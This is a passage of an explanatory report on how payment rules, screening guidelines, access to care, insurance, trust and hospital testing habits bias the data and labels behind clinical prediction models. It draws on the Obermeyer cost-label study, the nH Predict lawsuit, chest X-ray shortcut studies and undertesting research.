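| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
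| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group, which still accounted for almost as much of the avoidable cost. Each label is defensible, and the manufacturer had a reason to predict cost because saving money was one of the care program's goals. But the three models performed so similarly that ordinary accuracy measures would not have shown how much the choice of label mattered.

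Doctors made the final decisions for most patients, but they corrected only a little of the bias. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted illness at each score would have given 26.9%. So reviewers shouldn't assume that a clinician's approval will compensate for a bad label.

After Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Changing the label to one that combined health with cost, while keeping the same inputs and training process, reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. Because the finding was replicated nationally, it is much stronger evidence than a result from one hospital.

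### Billing codes and denied claims

A count of chronic conditions is a better label than cost for finding sick people, but it usually comes from diagnosis codes, which payment rules also affect. Medicare, the US public insurance program mainly for people over 65, pays private insurers to cover many of its members through Medicare Advantage. It pays more for sicker members so that insurers have less reason to avoid them. *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare* explains that the payment formula estimates sickness from age, sex and diagnosis codes. The formula groups selected codes into 115 categories, each with its own weight. In 2024 it fully or partly adjusted payments for about 65 million Americans, counting similar arrangements outside Medicare Advantage.

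An insurer therefore earns more when a doctor records a diagnosis in one of the categories, and nothing extra for other diagnoses. A doctor paid by the visit has much less reason to record every condition. The same patient could easily look sicker on paper under one arrangement than the other, and a model trained on both sets of records could treat the type of insurance as a sign of disease. When the government revises the categories, the recorded rate of a disease may change even though patients' health has not.

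Changing a label from cost to diagnoses can replace one payment effect with another. Obermeyer and colleagues partly guarded against this by also comparing blood pressure and laboratory values, which don't depend on a coder's choice. A reviewer can do the same. If recorded diabetes rises after a payment change while average blood sugar stays the same among the patients tested, the coding has probably changed. Laboratory values are still an incomplete check because they exist only for patients whose tests were ordered.

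Sometimes the label a model learns to predict is itself a payment decision. *A machine learning framework for predicting healthcare insurance claim denials* describes a model trained on 678,881 lines from claims that providers sent to a single American insurer between 2017 and 2024. The insurer had denied 31.9% of the lines. The model identified denied lines with an AUC of 0.865, but its top prediction for the insurer's stated reason, out of 67 possible reasons, was right only 26.9% of the time. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* includes a similar task, in which a model uses doctors' admission notes to predict whether the insurer will deny the claim.

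These models are meant to help hospitals fix their paperwork, and a denial is the right label for that purpose. But somebody could later misuse the prediction as evidence that the care was unnecessary, even though a denial reflects the insurer's rules and habits as well as the patient's condition.

It also depends on when someone records the outcome. *Variation in medical claim denials* compares the share of claims that different insurers deny at first with the share that stay denied after challenges:

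| Type of claim | Insurer | Denied at first | Still denied at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional services | Medicare Advantage | 10.5% | 4.1% |
| | Commercial | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| | Medicaid (for people with low incomes) | 15.1% | 7.4% |
| Inpatient care | Medicare Advantage | 20.0% | 8.3% |
| | Commercial | 14.9% | 4.1% |
| | Medicaid | 14.4% | 5.0% |

For professional services, a model trained on first decisions would learn that Medicare Advantage claims are more likely to be denied than commercial ones, while a model trained on final decisions would show almost no difference. A database might record both initial and final denials as "denied."

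### Screening guidelines

A screening guideline affects who is diagnosed by specifying who should be tested before they have symptoms. In the United States, it also affects payment, because most private insurers must cover the services that the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel, recommends.

Lung cancer is an example. Until March 2021, the task force recommended yearly scans for people aged 55 to 80 who had smoked at least 30 pack-years (a pack-year is a pack a day for a year) and who still smoked or had quit within 15 years. It then lowered the minimum age to 50 and the minimum exposure to 20 pack-years. A 52-year-old smoker with 25 pack-years and a small tumor that caused no symptoms would probably have gone undiagnosed in 2020 but could have been scanned and diagnosed in 2022.

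A model that predicts whether someone will receive a lung cancer diagnosis within a year would learn different risks from those two years. It would also learn from people outside the guideline, whose tumors enter the record only when they cause symptoms or appear on a scan done for another reason. The model could then give low scores to groups that nobody screened. If a hospital used those scores to decide whom to scan, it would keep missing tumors in those groups, and cancer would still look rare among them in the next dataset.

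One sign of this problem is a sudden rise in diagnoses at the guideline's minimum age. Cancer risk increases with age, but it wouldn't be expected to jump at exactly 50. A smooth rise in diagnoses doesn't rule the problem out, because patients and doctors follow guidelines unevenly, as Tang and colleagues found with mammograms.

### The kidney equation and other changes partway through

A dataset that covers several years can span a rule change. For example, the change to the kidney function equation affected a number that many models use, the diagnoses based on it, and the waiting list for transplants.

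Laboratories usually estimate how fast a patient's kidneys filter blood from the level of creatinine, a waste product, together with age and sex. A common equation from 2009 also multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. Were (2025), in *Role and Use of Race in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models*, describes the consequence: the equation overestimated kidney function in Black patients and delayed their diagnosis and referral to specialists. In September 2021 a task force of American kidney organizations recommended a new equation without race. (Whether models should use race at all is a wider dispute.)

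The multiplier could affect a patient's place in line for a kidney. In the United States, patients who are not on dialysis can start building up waiting time when their estimated kidney function falls to 20 or below. If the 2009 equation gave 18 before the multiplier, a White patient qualified, but a Black patient with the same creatinine, age and sex had an estimate of about 21 and had to wait until their kidneys got worse.

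In January 2023 the national transplant network began requiring hospitals to identify Black kidney candidates whom race-based estimates of kidney function had delayed and to correct their waiting times. By mid-March 2024, more than 14,300 candidates had gained an average of two years of waiting time, according to the United Network for Organ Sharing, which ran the system.

These changes can distort what a model learns. When a laboratory switches equations, recorded kidney function immediately falls among Black patients, and more of them meet the definition of kidney disease. Estimates for other patients tend to rise slightly, because researchers refitted the whole equation instead of just deleting the multiplier. Laboratories switched on different dates, so a model might treat a difference between two hospitals' equations as a difference between their patients. Data extracted in 2022 and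 in 2024 may also give different start dates for the same person's waiting time.

If the original creatinine values are available, developers can recalculate every estimate with the same equation, but this doesn't change the decisions doctors made using the old estimates. A patient who got no referral in 2018 still has no specialist visit, and perhaps no diagnosis, in that year's records.

The checklist's items on medical devices call for a similar check. According to Were, pulse oximeters, which clip onto a finger to measure oxygen in the blood, perform worse for Black patients. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed that manufacturers test these devices on more people and across a wider range of skin tones. If a hospital replaces its oximeters with better ones, its older and newer readings will differ, probably most for patients with dark skin. A reviewer who knows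 the replacement date can compare readings from before and after it.

### When a prediction influences payment

In the cases so far, payment rules affected the data a model learned from. A model's output can also affect what an insurer pays for, and therefore what later data contain. The best-known dispute concerns nH Predict, a tool from naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group. It estimates how long a patient will need care after a hospital stay (post-acute care), for example in a nursing facility.

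In *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, a critical account of the company, Potter (2026) explains that the tool compares a new patient with a database of about six million others and predicts the length of stay in days. Potter also reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length, and that staff who missed it risked discipline.

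If staff met that target, the recorded length of stay would no longer be independent evidence of how much care patients needed. Suppose the tool predicts 20 days and coverage ends on day 20. Many patients will leave then because they can't afford to stay, and the database will record their stays as 20 days. Anyone who checked the tool against those records would find it extremely accurate. A useful test would measure an outcome the insurer doesn't control, such as whether patients could walk safely or soon returned to the hospital.

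Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man in Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to Potter, UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other families are suing, and allege that the company used the nH Predict tool in place of doctors to deny care. UnitedHealth disputes this, and a spokesperson for Optum, another part of the group, told Becker's that the company does not use the tool to make coverage determinations (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

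The complaint alleges that patients appealed only about 0.2% of denials and won about 90% of those appeals. News reports often call the 90% nH Predict's error rate, but it covers only about two in every 1,000 denials. Nobody knows how many of the other 998 were wrong. People with strong cases and helpful relatives may be more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be far below 90%, but the low number of appeals isn't evidence that the denials were correct.

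In its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute claims more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is consistent with the families' allegation but doesn't establish that the tool caused it, since the insurer may have changed its staff and procedures at the same time. The court ordered the company to produce documents from 2017 onward partly so that the families could investigate what changed.

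The families filed the case in November 2023. A judge has since dismissed several claims because federal law overrides them, but allowed claims that UnitedHealth broke its contracts, which stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions. In March 2026 the court ordered the company to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, why the company developed it, whether it was meant to replace doctors' decisions, and how an internal AI board oversaw it. The company does not have to disclose the tool's data, rules, source code or underlying medical guidelines, because the court wasn't persuaded that these matter to the contract claims. The lawsuit may therefore reveal who made the decisions but not whether the predictions were too short for some groups of patients.

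By the end of September 2026, no court had decided whether nH Predict determined coverage. UnitedHealth Group denies nearly all the allegations and argues that the case should not proceed as a class action (*Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint*, 2026). In May, the court gave the families until December 31, 2026 to request class status and planned for the case to be ready for trial in December 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). At a hearing on September 1, it extended the deadline for the families' expert evidence to October 14 and asked both sides to propose new dates for the remaining steps (*Scheduling Order*, 2026).

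### What to ask, and where to look

A reviewer can answer most questions at this level from documents held outside the modeling team. If a rule changed during the study period, the reviewer needs both the old and current versions.

| Question | Document |
|---|---|
| Which database field is the label, and what event creates an entry in it? | The data dictionary and the code that builds the label |
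| Could two equally ill patients have different labels because of what their insurers cover? | Each insurer's benefit booklet and coverage policies |
| Did recording this diagnosis increase anyone's payment? | The payment formula's list of diagnosis codes, for each year of data |
| Does "denied" mean the first decision or the final one? | The claims database manual and the appeal records |
| Who was eligible for the test behind the diagnosis? | Dated versions of the screening guideline |
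| Did an equation, a coding system or a device change during the period? | Laboratory change logs, equipment purchase records and regulators' notices |
| Did a public benefit start or end in some of the places covered? | State or national eligibility rules, with their start dates |
| Which specific rule or practice does "structural discrimination" refer to here? | The text of the rule, or figures showing how staff applied it to each group |
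| Did an earlier model's prediction influence the care or payment in the data? | The vendor's contract, staff targets and the written procedure for overriding the prediction |

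## Community: when access, insurance and trust decide who is in the data

Two people covered by the same payment rules and screening guidelines can have very different medical records if one has trouble getting to a doctor. Most of the checklist's community items, such as access to care, insurance, trust and transport, cover reasons for that difference. They are harder to review than policies because no document lists the visits people didn't make.

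### From a missed visit to a low score

Suppose two people are developing type 2 diabetes at the same rate. One sees a doctor three times a year. The other works shifts, lives an hour from the clinic and goes once every two years.

1. The clinic measures the first person's blood sugar and blood pressure several times, and the second person's once or never.
2. The first person's doctor records high blood pressure and obesity. The second person has both conditions too, but nobody has written them down.
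3. Developers turn each record into inputs for a model. For a diagnosis, they typically enter 1 if the code is present and 0 if it isn't, so an undiagnosed condition looks the same as no condition.
4. The model gives the second person a low score, because few people in the training data with such short records went on to get a diabetes diagnosis.
5. The second person develops diabetes and nobody tests for it. In the dataset, the low score counts as correct.

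The last step makes the problem hard to detect. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 people develop diabetes in each of two districts, and doctors diagnose 90 of them in the first and 50 in the second. A model that fits these records perfectly will predict average risks of 9% and 5%. Anyone who checks the predictions against diagnoses will find them exactly right, although the true risk is 10% in both districts.

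A blank field can also mean that another clinic made the diagnosis. *Electronic health records and stratified psychiatry* raises this problem for mental health records, where a patient may have received care elsewhere for a while. Emily Getzen and Qi Long of the University of Pennsylvania told Penn LDI, the university's health economics institute, that people with poor access to care may be especially likely to use several clinics. Each clinic then has only part of their history.

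### Measuring what the record lacks

Researchers usually can't tell what is missing from a health record. In a study published in January 2023, Getzen, Long and colleagues therefore deleted parts of real records to simulate different levels of access to care. They deleted related entries together because a model can still infer diabetes from an insulin prescription when the diagnosis is missing, so deleting entries at random understates the damage. The models predicted poorly for patients with low simulated access, and Penn LDI reports strong disparities for Black patients in predicting hypertension and diabetes. The method's weakness is that the researchers had to decide how much to delete.

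Another approach is to ask patients about their access to care. Zink, Luan and Chen (2024), in *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance*, used data from All of Us, a US government research program whose volunteers answer surveys and share their health records. Of 134,513 participants, 42.9% had trouble affording care in the previous year and 34.6% had delayed it, with some overlap. Few of these participants can have been uninsured, because *Sociodemographic Drivers of Delays in Seeking Medical Care*, a 2026 analysis of the same program, reports that only 4.8% of its participants lacked insurance. Reviewers therefore can't use insurance status as a measure of access.

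Zink and colleagues checked whether 37 conditions that participants said they had also appeared in their records. For 29 of the 37, people who had delayed care or struggled to afford it were more likely to have no matching diagnosis. Among those who reported hypertension, the diagnosis was missing for 47% of people with poor access and 41% with standard access. For depression, the figures were 64% and 60%.

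These gaps are real but fairly small, and the 41% is at least as striking. Many people with no trouble getting care also had conditions missing from their records, perhaps because All of Us receives records only from participating clinics. Zink and colleagues found that poor access lowered the chance of a recorded diagnosis by only about one percentage point, after adjusting for the condition and whether the participant reported it. The effect doubled when they searched only the previous year of records, as many prediction models do. Developers who choose a short window may therefore make the access problem worse.

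They then trained a model on the records of 52,046 people to predict new diagnoses of type 2 diabetes within two years. Its AUC did not differ significantly with access to care. Its sensitivity, the share of true cases it flagged at a single cutoff, was 66.4% for people with standard access, 58.2% for people who struggled to afford care and 57.0% for people who had delayed it. This fits the sequence above, in which people with sparse records get lower scores and fall below the cutoff.

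The size of the gap is less certain than the paper's margins of error, all under one point, suggest. Only 0.6% of the sample, roughly 310 people across all the groups, got a diabetes diagnosis. With so few cases, chance alone could move each group's sensitivity by seven to ten points in either direction.

When the researchers added standard access as a model input, the AUC did not change and sensitivity rose slightly for people who had delayed care. Adding patient-reported conditions helped much more, raising sensitivity among people who struggled to afford care from 58.2% to 69.4% and nearly closing the gap. However, the sample excluded people with diabetes in their records but not those who only reported having it. If the reported conditions included diabetes, some of the improvement came from patients reporting a disease that their clinic hadn't yet recorded.

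Filling gaps in patient data doesn't always help the people with the most gaps. *Missingness and Equity of Clinical Model Predictive Performance*, a 2023 dissertation, reports that more complete problem lists (a patient's running list of diagnoses) improved a triage model for both Black and White patients, but more for White patients. In a second model, which selected patients for palliative care, none of the methods for handling missing data removed the disparities. The worst was a common method that adds an input to mark each missing value.

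Many developers remove patients with thin records from their data. *Biases in Race and Ethnicity Introduced by Filtering Electronic Health Records* (2025) tested 19 common filters, such as requiring at least one prescription or six years of history, on four databases with about 12 million patients. At Cedars-Sinai, a hospital system in Los Angeles, the six-year rule kept only 18% of patients, and 16 of the 19 filters removed significantly more Black patients than White patients. At Columbia University's medical center, the filters affected American Indian and Alaska Native patients most. A filter meant as a quality check can therefore also select for patients with steady access to care.

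### Reading insurance from a normal chest X-ray

Insurance affects who gets an appointment, and traces of it can also appear in data that seem purely biological. In *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) trained image models to tell patients with private insurance from those with public insurance (Medicaid or Medicare). They used two publicly available datasets, MIMIC from a hospital in Boston and CheXpert from Stanford.

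The researchers used only frontal images of patients under 65, since nearly everyone older has Medicare. The images also had to be labeled "no finding" and show no medical devices, so that the models couldn't rely on a visible disease or a tube. This left 36,255 images from MIMIC and 6,261 from CheXpert, which the researchers divided so that no patient appeared in both the training and test sets.

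| Test of the best-performing type of model | AUC, MIMIC | AUC, CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on all patients | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Trained on White patients only | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Trained with random insurance labels | 0.50 | Not tested |

Two other types of image model did worse, with AUCs of 0.61 to 0.67. An AUC of 0.70 is far too low to identify an individual patient's insurance, but it is clearly above chance.

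The result for White patients makes race an unlikely explanation. Chen and colleagues also trained five models on age, race and sex together, without images, and the best reached an AUC of 0.59. However, they divided age into only three bands (1–39, 40–49 and 50–64). An X-ray contains finer information about age than that, so this control may underestimate how much of the signal age explains.

To find where the signal was, the researchers divided each image into nine squares. Blacking out any one square barely lowered the model's AUC, which stayed between 0.65 and 0.67. When they kept one square and blacked out the rest, the AUC ranged from 0.59 for the lower right to 0.64 for the upper left. The signal was therefore spread across the image, with somewhat more of it in the upper two thirds.

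Chen and colleagues think the signal probably comes from the body, for example bone or soft tissue affected by nutrition and stress over many years. They accept that positioning, exposure or equipment could also contribute, but argue that differences between hospitals can't fully explain it because the MIMIC images, which come from a single hospital, gave the strongest result. That argument is weak because they attribute the lower CheXpert scores to fewer and smaller images, so little can be learned about equipment from the comparison. A difference in exposure would also affect the whole image.

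Illness is another possibility, because people under 65 generally qualify for Medicare through disability or a few serious diseases. The public group therefore includes people who are sick as well as poor. The researchers kept both standing and bedside views, so a panel could start by comparing the share of bedside images in the two insurance groups.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, had already reached an AUC of 0.70 on the MIMIC collection, but their model separated Medicaid patients from everyone else, at all ages and with or without disease. They suspected that it was mostly detecting age. Predicting Medicaid from age alone, with no image, also gave an AUC of 0.70. Their model could estimate age very well from an X-ray, and heatmaps for the insurance task highlighted the edges of bones and joints, where age leaves visible signs.

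The matching AUCs are a coincidence, and the two studies support different conclusions. Age alone can explain the 2020 study's result, so it gives no evidence of any other social signal. The later study shows that among younger patients with apparently normal X-rays, something beyond race and broad age band distinguishes the insurance groups, but it does not identify what.

Jabbour and colleagues showed that a model for diagnosing disease can use insurance as a shortcut. They built a training set in which insurance and pneumonia coincided perfectly, and a model trained on it did substantially worse on patients for whom the two were unrelated. Real datasets are rarely so lopsided, and neither of the earlier results shows that diagnostic models use this shortcut in practice, so a reviewer would still need to compare a model's error rates by insurance group.

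### What surveys of trust can support

The checklist lists trust in healthcare and trust in new technology as separate items, but they seem closely linked. Nong and Platt (2025), in *Patients’ Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,039 US adults in June and July 2023. About 66% had low trust in their health system to use AI responsibly, and 58% had low trust that it would make sure an AI tool didn't harm them. People with high general trust in the health system had about four times the odds of trusting it with AI. Knowing more about AI made no clear difference, although the survey measured this with a single true-or-false question.

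People who had experienced discrimination while seeking care had 34% lower odds of trusting the system to use AI responsibly. If 35 of every 100 people without such an experience trusted it, about 26 of every 100 people with one would. Their odds of trusting the system to protect them from harm were 43% lower.

Race predicted trust poorly once the analysis accounted for discrimination and general trust. Black respondents were no less likely than White respondents to trust the system to use AI responsibly, and slightly more likely to trust it to protect them from harm. Asian respondents were the most likely to trust it to use AI responsibly. In Britain, *What are the perceptions and concerns of people living with diabetes* (2025) found that Black and Asian respondents viewed AI in diabetic eye screening less positively than White respondents did. A panel therefore shouldn't rely on a survey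 from one country to assume that a group in another distrusts AI.

The wording of the question matters too. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (2025) asked about AI itself instead of the institution using it, and 43.6% of about 13,500 patients trusted AI to give accurate information about their diagnosis. All of these figures describe attitudes. To affect a dataset, distrust has to change what people do, and it could do so in several ways:

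- **Consent.** People who distrust a hospital may refuse to let researchers use their records, just as they may stay out of clinical trials. This limits the All of Us findings as well, because everyone in that program agreed to take part.
- **Portal use.** People who avoid a hospital's website leave the same gaps as people who can't use it, so their symptoms may look milder than they are.
- **Follow-up.** If someone doesn't return after an abnormal test, the record may never show what the abnormality was. Developers may then label the case as healthy.

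Nong and Platt did not measure any of these behaviors, so the size of each effect is conjecture. The closest measured evidence comes from Zink and colleagues, whose participants gave nervousness as one reason for delaying care, but a person can be nervous about a diagnosis and still trust the doctor. Low portal use is not clear evidence of distrust either. In a National Academies publication, the informatics researcher Guilherme Del Fiol describes a digital divide between clinics as well as between patients, so some patients may have no good portal to use. A panel that suspects distrust should first check whether the clinic offered the service and whether patients could use it.

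### Who benefits from a correct prediction

Access and insurance also matter after a model has made its prediction. Wang, Hogg and colleagues (2023), in *Development and Integration of Machine Learning Algorithm to Identify Peripheral Arterial Disease*, interviewed all 12 staff members involved in introducing a model for detecting the disease at Duke Health in North Carolina. Peripheral arterial disease, which doctors often miss, narrows the arteries, usually in the legs, and can lead to amputation.

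The model identified more than 1,000 patients a week. A team of specialists, nurses and pharmacists met for an hour each week to discuss about 20 of them and send advice to their primary care doctors. About two thirds of the patients they discussed received some intervention. Before that, a patient had to pass several hurdles that had nothing to do with the severity of the disease:

- **Data.** One clinician said that about 20% of the population had no data in the system because their doctors used other record software. Another staff member said these patients were more often older, poorer, sicker and non-White.
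- **Insurance.** Only some insurance agreements covered the care managers and pharmacists who carried out the plan. The pilot therefore accepted only patients with certain plans.
- **An appointment.** The team gave priority to patients who would see their primary care doctor within a week, because the doctor was more likely to act on the advice. Patients who rarely saw a doctor were left waiting.

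The appointment rule was a reasonable way to get results from a small pilot, and staff recognized that they might need to change it. But it favored people who already had good access, and an audit of the model's scores alone would not reveal this.

The study has no figures on how many high-risk patients lost out because of their insurance, and the staff did not know. Wang and colleagues did not interview any patients. The interviews are good evidence of how the hurdles worked, but not of how much harm they did.

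### Transport, safety and local campaigns

Transport affects records mainly through missed and delayed visits. The 2026 analysis of All of Us treats travel as a separate barrier from financial and psychosocial reasons for delay. A reviewer can look for this effect by comparing missed appointments with travel time by bus, since distance on a map is a poor measure of how hard a trip is for someone without a car.

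Neighborhood safety could affect models that use step counts from phones or watches. People who avoid walking in a dangerous neighborhood may record few steps, which could lead a model to underestimate their fitness. This is a hypothesis for a panel to check. Health promotion can have the opposite effect to poor access by increasing the number of recorded diagnoses. After a local screening drive, an area may look less healthy than a neighboring one where nobody was tested.

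### Questions and counts

Reviewers need people who know the area to answer some questions. Which specialists accept Medicaid? Did a clinic close during the study period? Where do residents go when they can't get an appointment? Has the hospital done something that made people stop coming?

The data team can answer other questions with counts by insurance type, neighborhood and race. Each breakdown needs a row for "unknown." At Columbia, race was unknown for 60% of patients, and *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information* (2026) notes that about one in five people on Medicaid have no recorded race or ethnicity. Dropping those patients may hide the gap the reviewer is looking for.

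| Question | Counts to request |
|---|---|
| Whose records are too thin to show that they are healthy? | Visits per person per year, and the share of people with only one visit |
| Does a blank mean "normal" or "never tested"? | People with no result for each test the model relies on |
| Did cleaning the data remove people with poor access? | Patients before and after each filter |
| Are diagnoses missing? | Conditions that patients reported in a survey but that don't appear in their records |
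| Do some patients get their care elsewhere? | Patients whose primary care doctor uses another record system |
| Did people decline to take part, or did nobody ask them? | People invited, people who consented and people who completed follow-up |
| Could an image reflect how or where staff took it? | Standing and bedside views, and machines used, for each insurance type |
| Who benefits once the model is in use? | People flagged, people whose insurance covers the next step, and people who received it |

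## Organization: when equipment, time and testing habits shape the record

Hospital staff decide which machine takes a patient's X-ray, whether to order a blood test and how often to check on the patient. These decisions depend partly on how ill the patient is and partly on the hospital's equipment, staffing and habits. A model trained on the records can't easily separate the effects of illness from those of the hospital.

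### Scanners that give away the diagnosis

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) collected 23,602 hip X-rays from 9,024 patients. About 3% of the X-rays showed a fracture. The researchers trained one model to detect fractures and 19 others to predict facts that a hip X-ray isn't meant to show. Five of these facts concerned the patient, such as age or a recent fall, and 14 concerned the hospital's routine, such as the scanner used or the urgency of the order.

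All 20 models beat chance. One identified the type of scanner with an AUC of 1.00. Another predicted whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority, and its AUC of 0.79 was about the same as the fracture model's 0.78.

To find out what the fracture model relied on, the researchers built test sets in which patients with and without fractures were increasingly alike.

| What the two groups had in common | AUC for fracture |
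|---|---|
| Nothing (random selection) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All the patient characteristics | 0.67 |
| Patient characteristics and hospital routine | 0.52 |

In the last test, the model did no better than chance. A separate model that used only the hospital's routine data, with no image, reached 0.89. Staff had presumably already sorted patients by risk when they chose a scanner and an urgency level.

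Other X-ray models may not work this way. Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on another group's hip fracture model, and its AUC stayed at 0.99, although they had fewer variables to match on. Their own model used image features learned from everyday photographs, which may capture a scanner's style better than they capture a thin fracture line. The test is worth requesting because a model that detects the disease itself should pass it.

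### X-ray views and separate thresholds

The panel's findings on exposure and collarbones suggested that chest X-ray models detect how staff took the image. Lotter (2024) studied this directly in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*. According to *RadDiff* (2026), Lotter described how such factors make patients of certain races appear less abnormal, causing models to learn the wrong cues and miss disease.

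Lotter's remedy was a separate decision threshold for each X-ray view. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reduced the difference between racial groups in underdiagnosis, where a model classifies a sick patient as healthy.

Suppose a model gives higher scores to bedside images, so a single threshold catches 90% of disease on bedside images but only 60% on standing ones. In the Boston dataset, 68.9% of Black patients' images and 75.9% of White patients' images were taken at the bedside. If sick patients have the same mix of views, the model will catch about 81% of disease in Black patients and 83% in White patients. The developers can close this gap by lowering the threshold for standing images and raising it for bedside images until each catches 80%. They need to know only the view, not the patient's race. The lower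 threshold will cause more false alarms on standing images.

In this example, even a 30-point difference between views produces only a two-point difference between the groups, because their mixes of views are fairly similar. A larger gap must have other causes too, so the method can't fully explain it.

Lotfinia and colleagues found such gaps among 117 chest X-ray models, which covered 13 findings and used nine publicly available image encoders (networks that convert an image into numbers). Each model used one threshold for all patients. In the median model, the gap between the highest and lowest false positive rates among racial groups was 12 percentage points at the Boston hospital and 6 at Stanford. Averaged over the two hospitals, the gap was statistically significant in 114 models. It remained significant in 102 when the researchers compared only images with the same view, and in 88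 when the patients were also of similar age. Some of that decline may be due to smaller groups, so view and age probably explain only part of the gap.

A low false positive rate can come with more missed findings. Among Boston patients under 40, the models wrongly flagged a median of 13% of images without the finding for Hispanic patients and 28% for White patients. But they caught the finding in only 50% of affected images for Hispanic patients, compared with 70% for White patients. Hispanic patients' scores were lower overall, so a smaller share of their images reached the shared threshold, with or without the finding.

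Retraining didn't help much. The gaps were about as large when the researchers trained encoders on racially balanced data, and even when they used an encoder with random settings. They suggest examining the thresholds first but didn't test that remedy.

Their results also include two warnings for anyone who compares groups:

- **Mixed hospitals.** When the researchers pooled all the patients, 40 of the 117 models had a significant racial difference in AUC. Within either hospital, none did. All the Hispanic test patients came from Boston and most of the Asian patients from Stanford, so a difference between hospitals could look like a difference between races.
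- **Repeated images.** Some patients have many X-rays. The researchers randomly reassigned race among patients, so that any remaining gap was due to chance. A test that treated each image as a separate patient still found a significant gap in false positive rates 52% of the time, compared with 5% for a test that kept each patient's images together.

A model that can recognize race doesn't necessarily use it to detect disease. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 230,697 images from the Boston hospital. Simple models could tell Black from White patients using the encoders' output, with an average AUC of 0.83. Removing that information lowered the AUC for detecting findings by only 0.0015, while removing information about heart failure lowered it by 0.018. The method removes only what a simple linear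 model can use, and a more flexible model could still recover race. A panel that learns a model can recognize race should still treat this as a reason to look at how staff took the images, not as proof of harm.

### Patients nobody tested

Developers training a model to predict serious infections need to know which patients had one. They often record "no infection" for patients who never had a blood culture. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) uses the term "disparate censorship" for differences in testing rates between groups of patients. The group with fewer tests can then look healthier than it is, as happens when diabetes goes undiagnosed in people who rarely see a doctor.

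Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, measured how often this could happen in two emergency departments. They used 336,824 visits to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and 541,310 to Michigan Medicine in Ann Arbor. All of these patients had reached a hospital, so the gaps differ from missing data caused by poor access.

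The researchers paired visits by Black and White patients who had the same age, sex, main complaint and triage score (a nurse's rating of urgency). Before pairing, 69.6% of White patients and 60.5% of Black patients in Boston had a complete blood count. Pairing removed most of that gap:

| Test | White patients, Boston | Black patients, Boston | Difference in points, Boston | Difference in points, Michigan |
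|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 63.0% | 61.3% | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Metabolic panel | 63.2% | 61.7% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Blood culture | 10.3% | 9.5% | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Troponin (a sign of heart damage) | 17.2% | 19.3% | −2.1 | −2.2 |

The remaining differences are small, but they can matter for a rare test. Black patients in Boston had about 8% fewer blood cultures than similar White patients. If the missing cultures would have found infections as often as the others did, Black patients would have 92 recorded infections for every 100 among White patients with the same true rate. This probably overestimates the gap, because doctors tend to skip the patients who worry them least. The difference is reversed for troponin, so a model of heart damage could have the opposite error, and a panel can't assume that the group facing discrimination always gets fewer tests.

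Chang and colleagues couldn't tell whether doctors undertested one group or overtested the other. This matters because extra tests that find nothing do little damage to the labels. The triage score may be biased, but the results were similar without it. The pairing also left out about half of Black patients' visits in Boston and 31% in Michigan. Both sites are teaching hospitals, so results may differ in other emergency departments.

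There is no simple fix when untested patients are labeled healthy. Developers could train only on tested patients, but this discards most of the data, and the model wouldn't apply to anyone else. Removing race as an input doesn't help if other inputs are correlated with it. Chang and colleagues suggest treating untested patients as unknown instead of healthy, though many methods for doing this assume that labels are missing at random. A reviewer can at least ask how many of the "healthy" labels come from a test.

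The time when a test is ordered can also help predict a patient's outcome. Agniel and colleagues, cited by Badgeley and colleagues, studied laboratory tests associated with patients' deaths and found that for 68% of them, the time of the order predicted death better than the result did. A doctor who orders a test at 3 a.m. is probably already worried. A model can learn to use the order time as a sign of that worry, but its predictions may get worse if the hospital starts ordering the same test for everyone at 6 a.m.

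### Oximeters and dark skin

Pulse oximeters estimate blood oxygen with light, and skin pigment can affect the reading. An arterial blood test is more accurate, but staff have to draw blood from an artery. In occult hypoxemia, the oximeter gives a reassuring reading even though the patient's oxygen is low.

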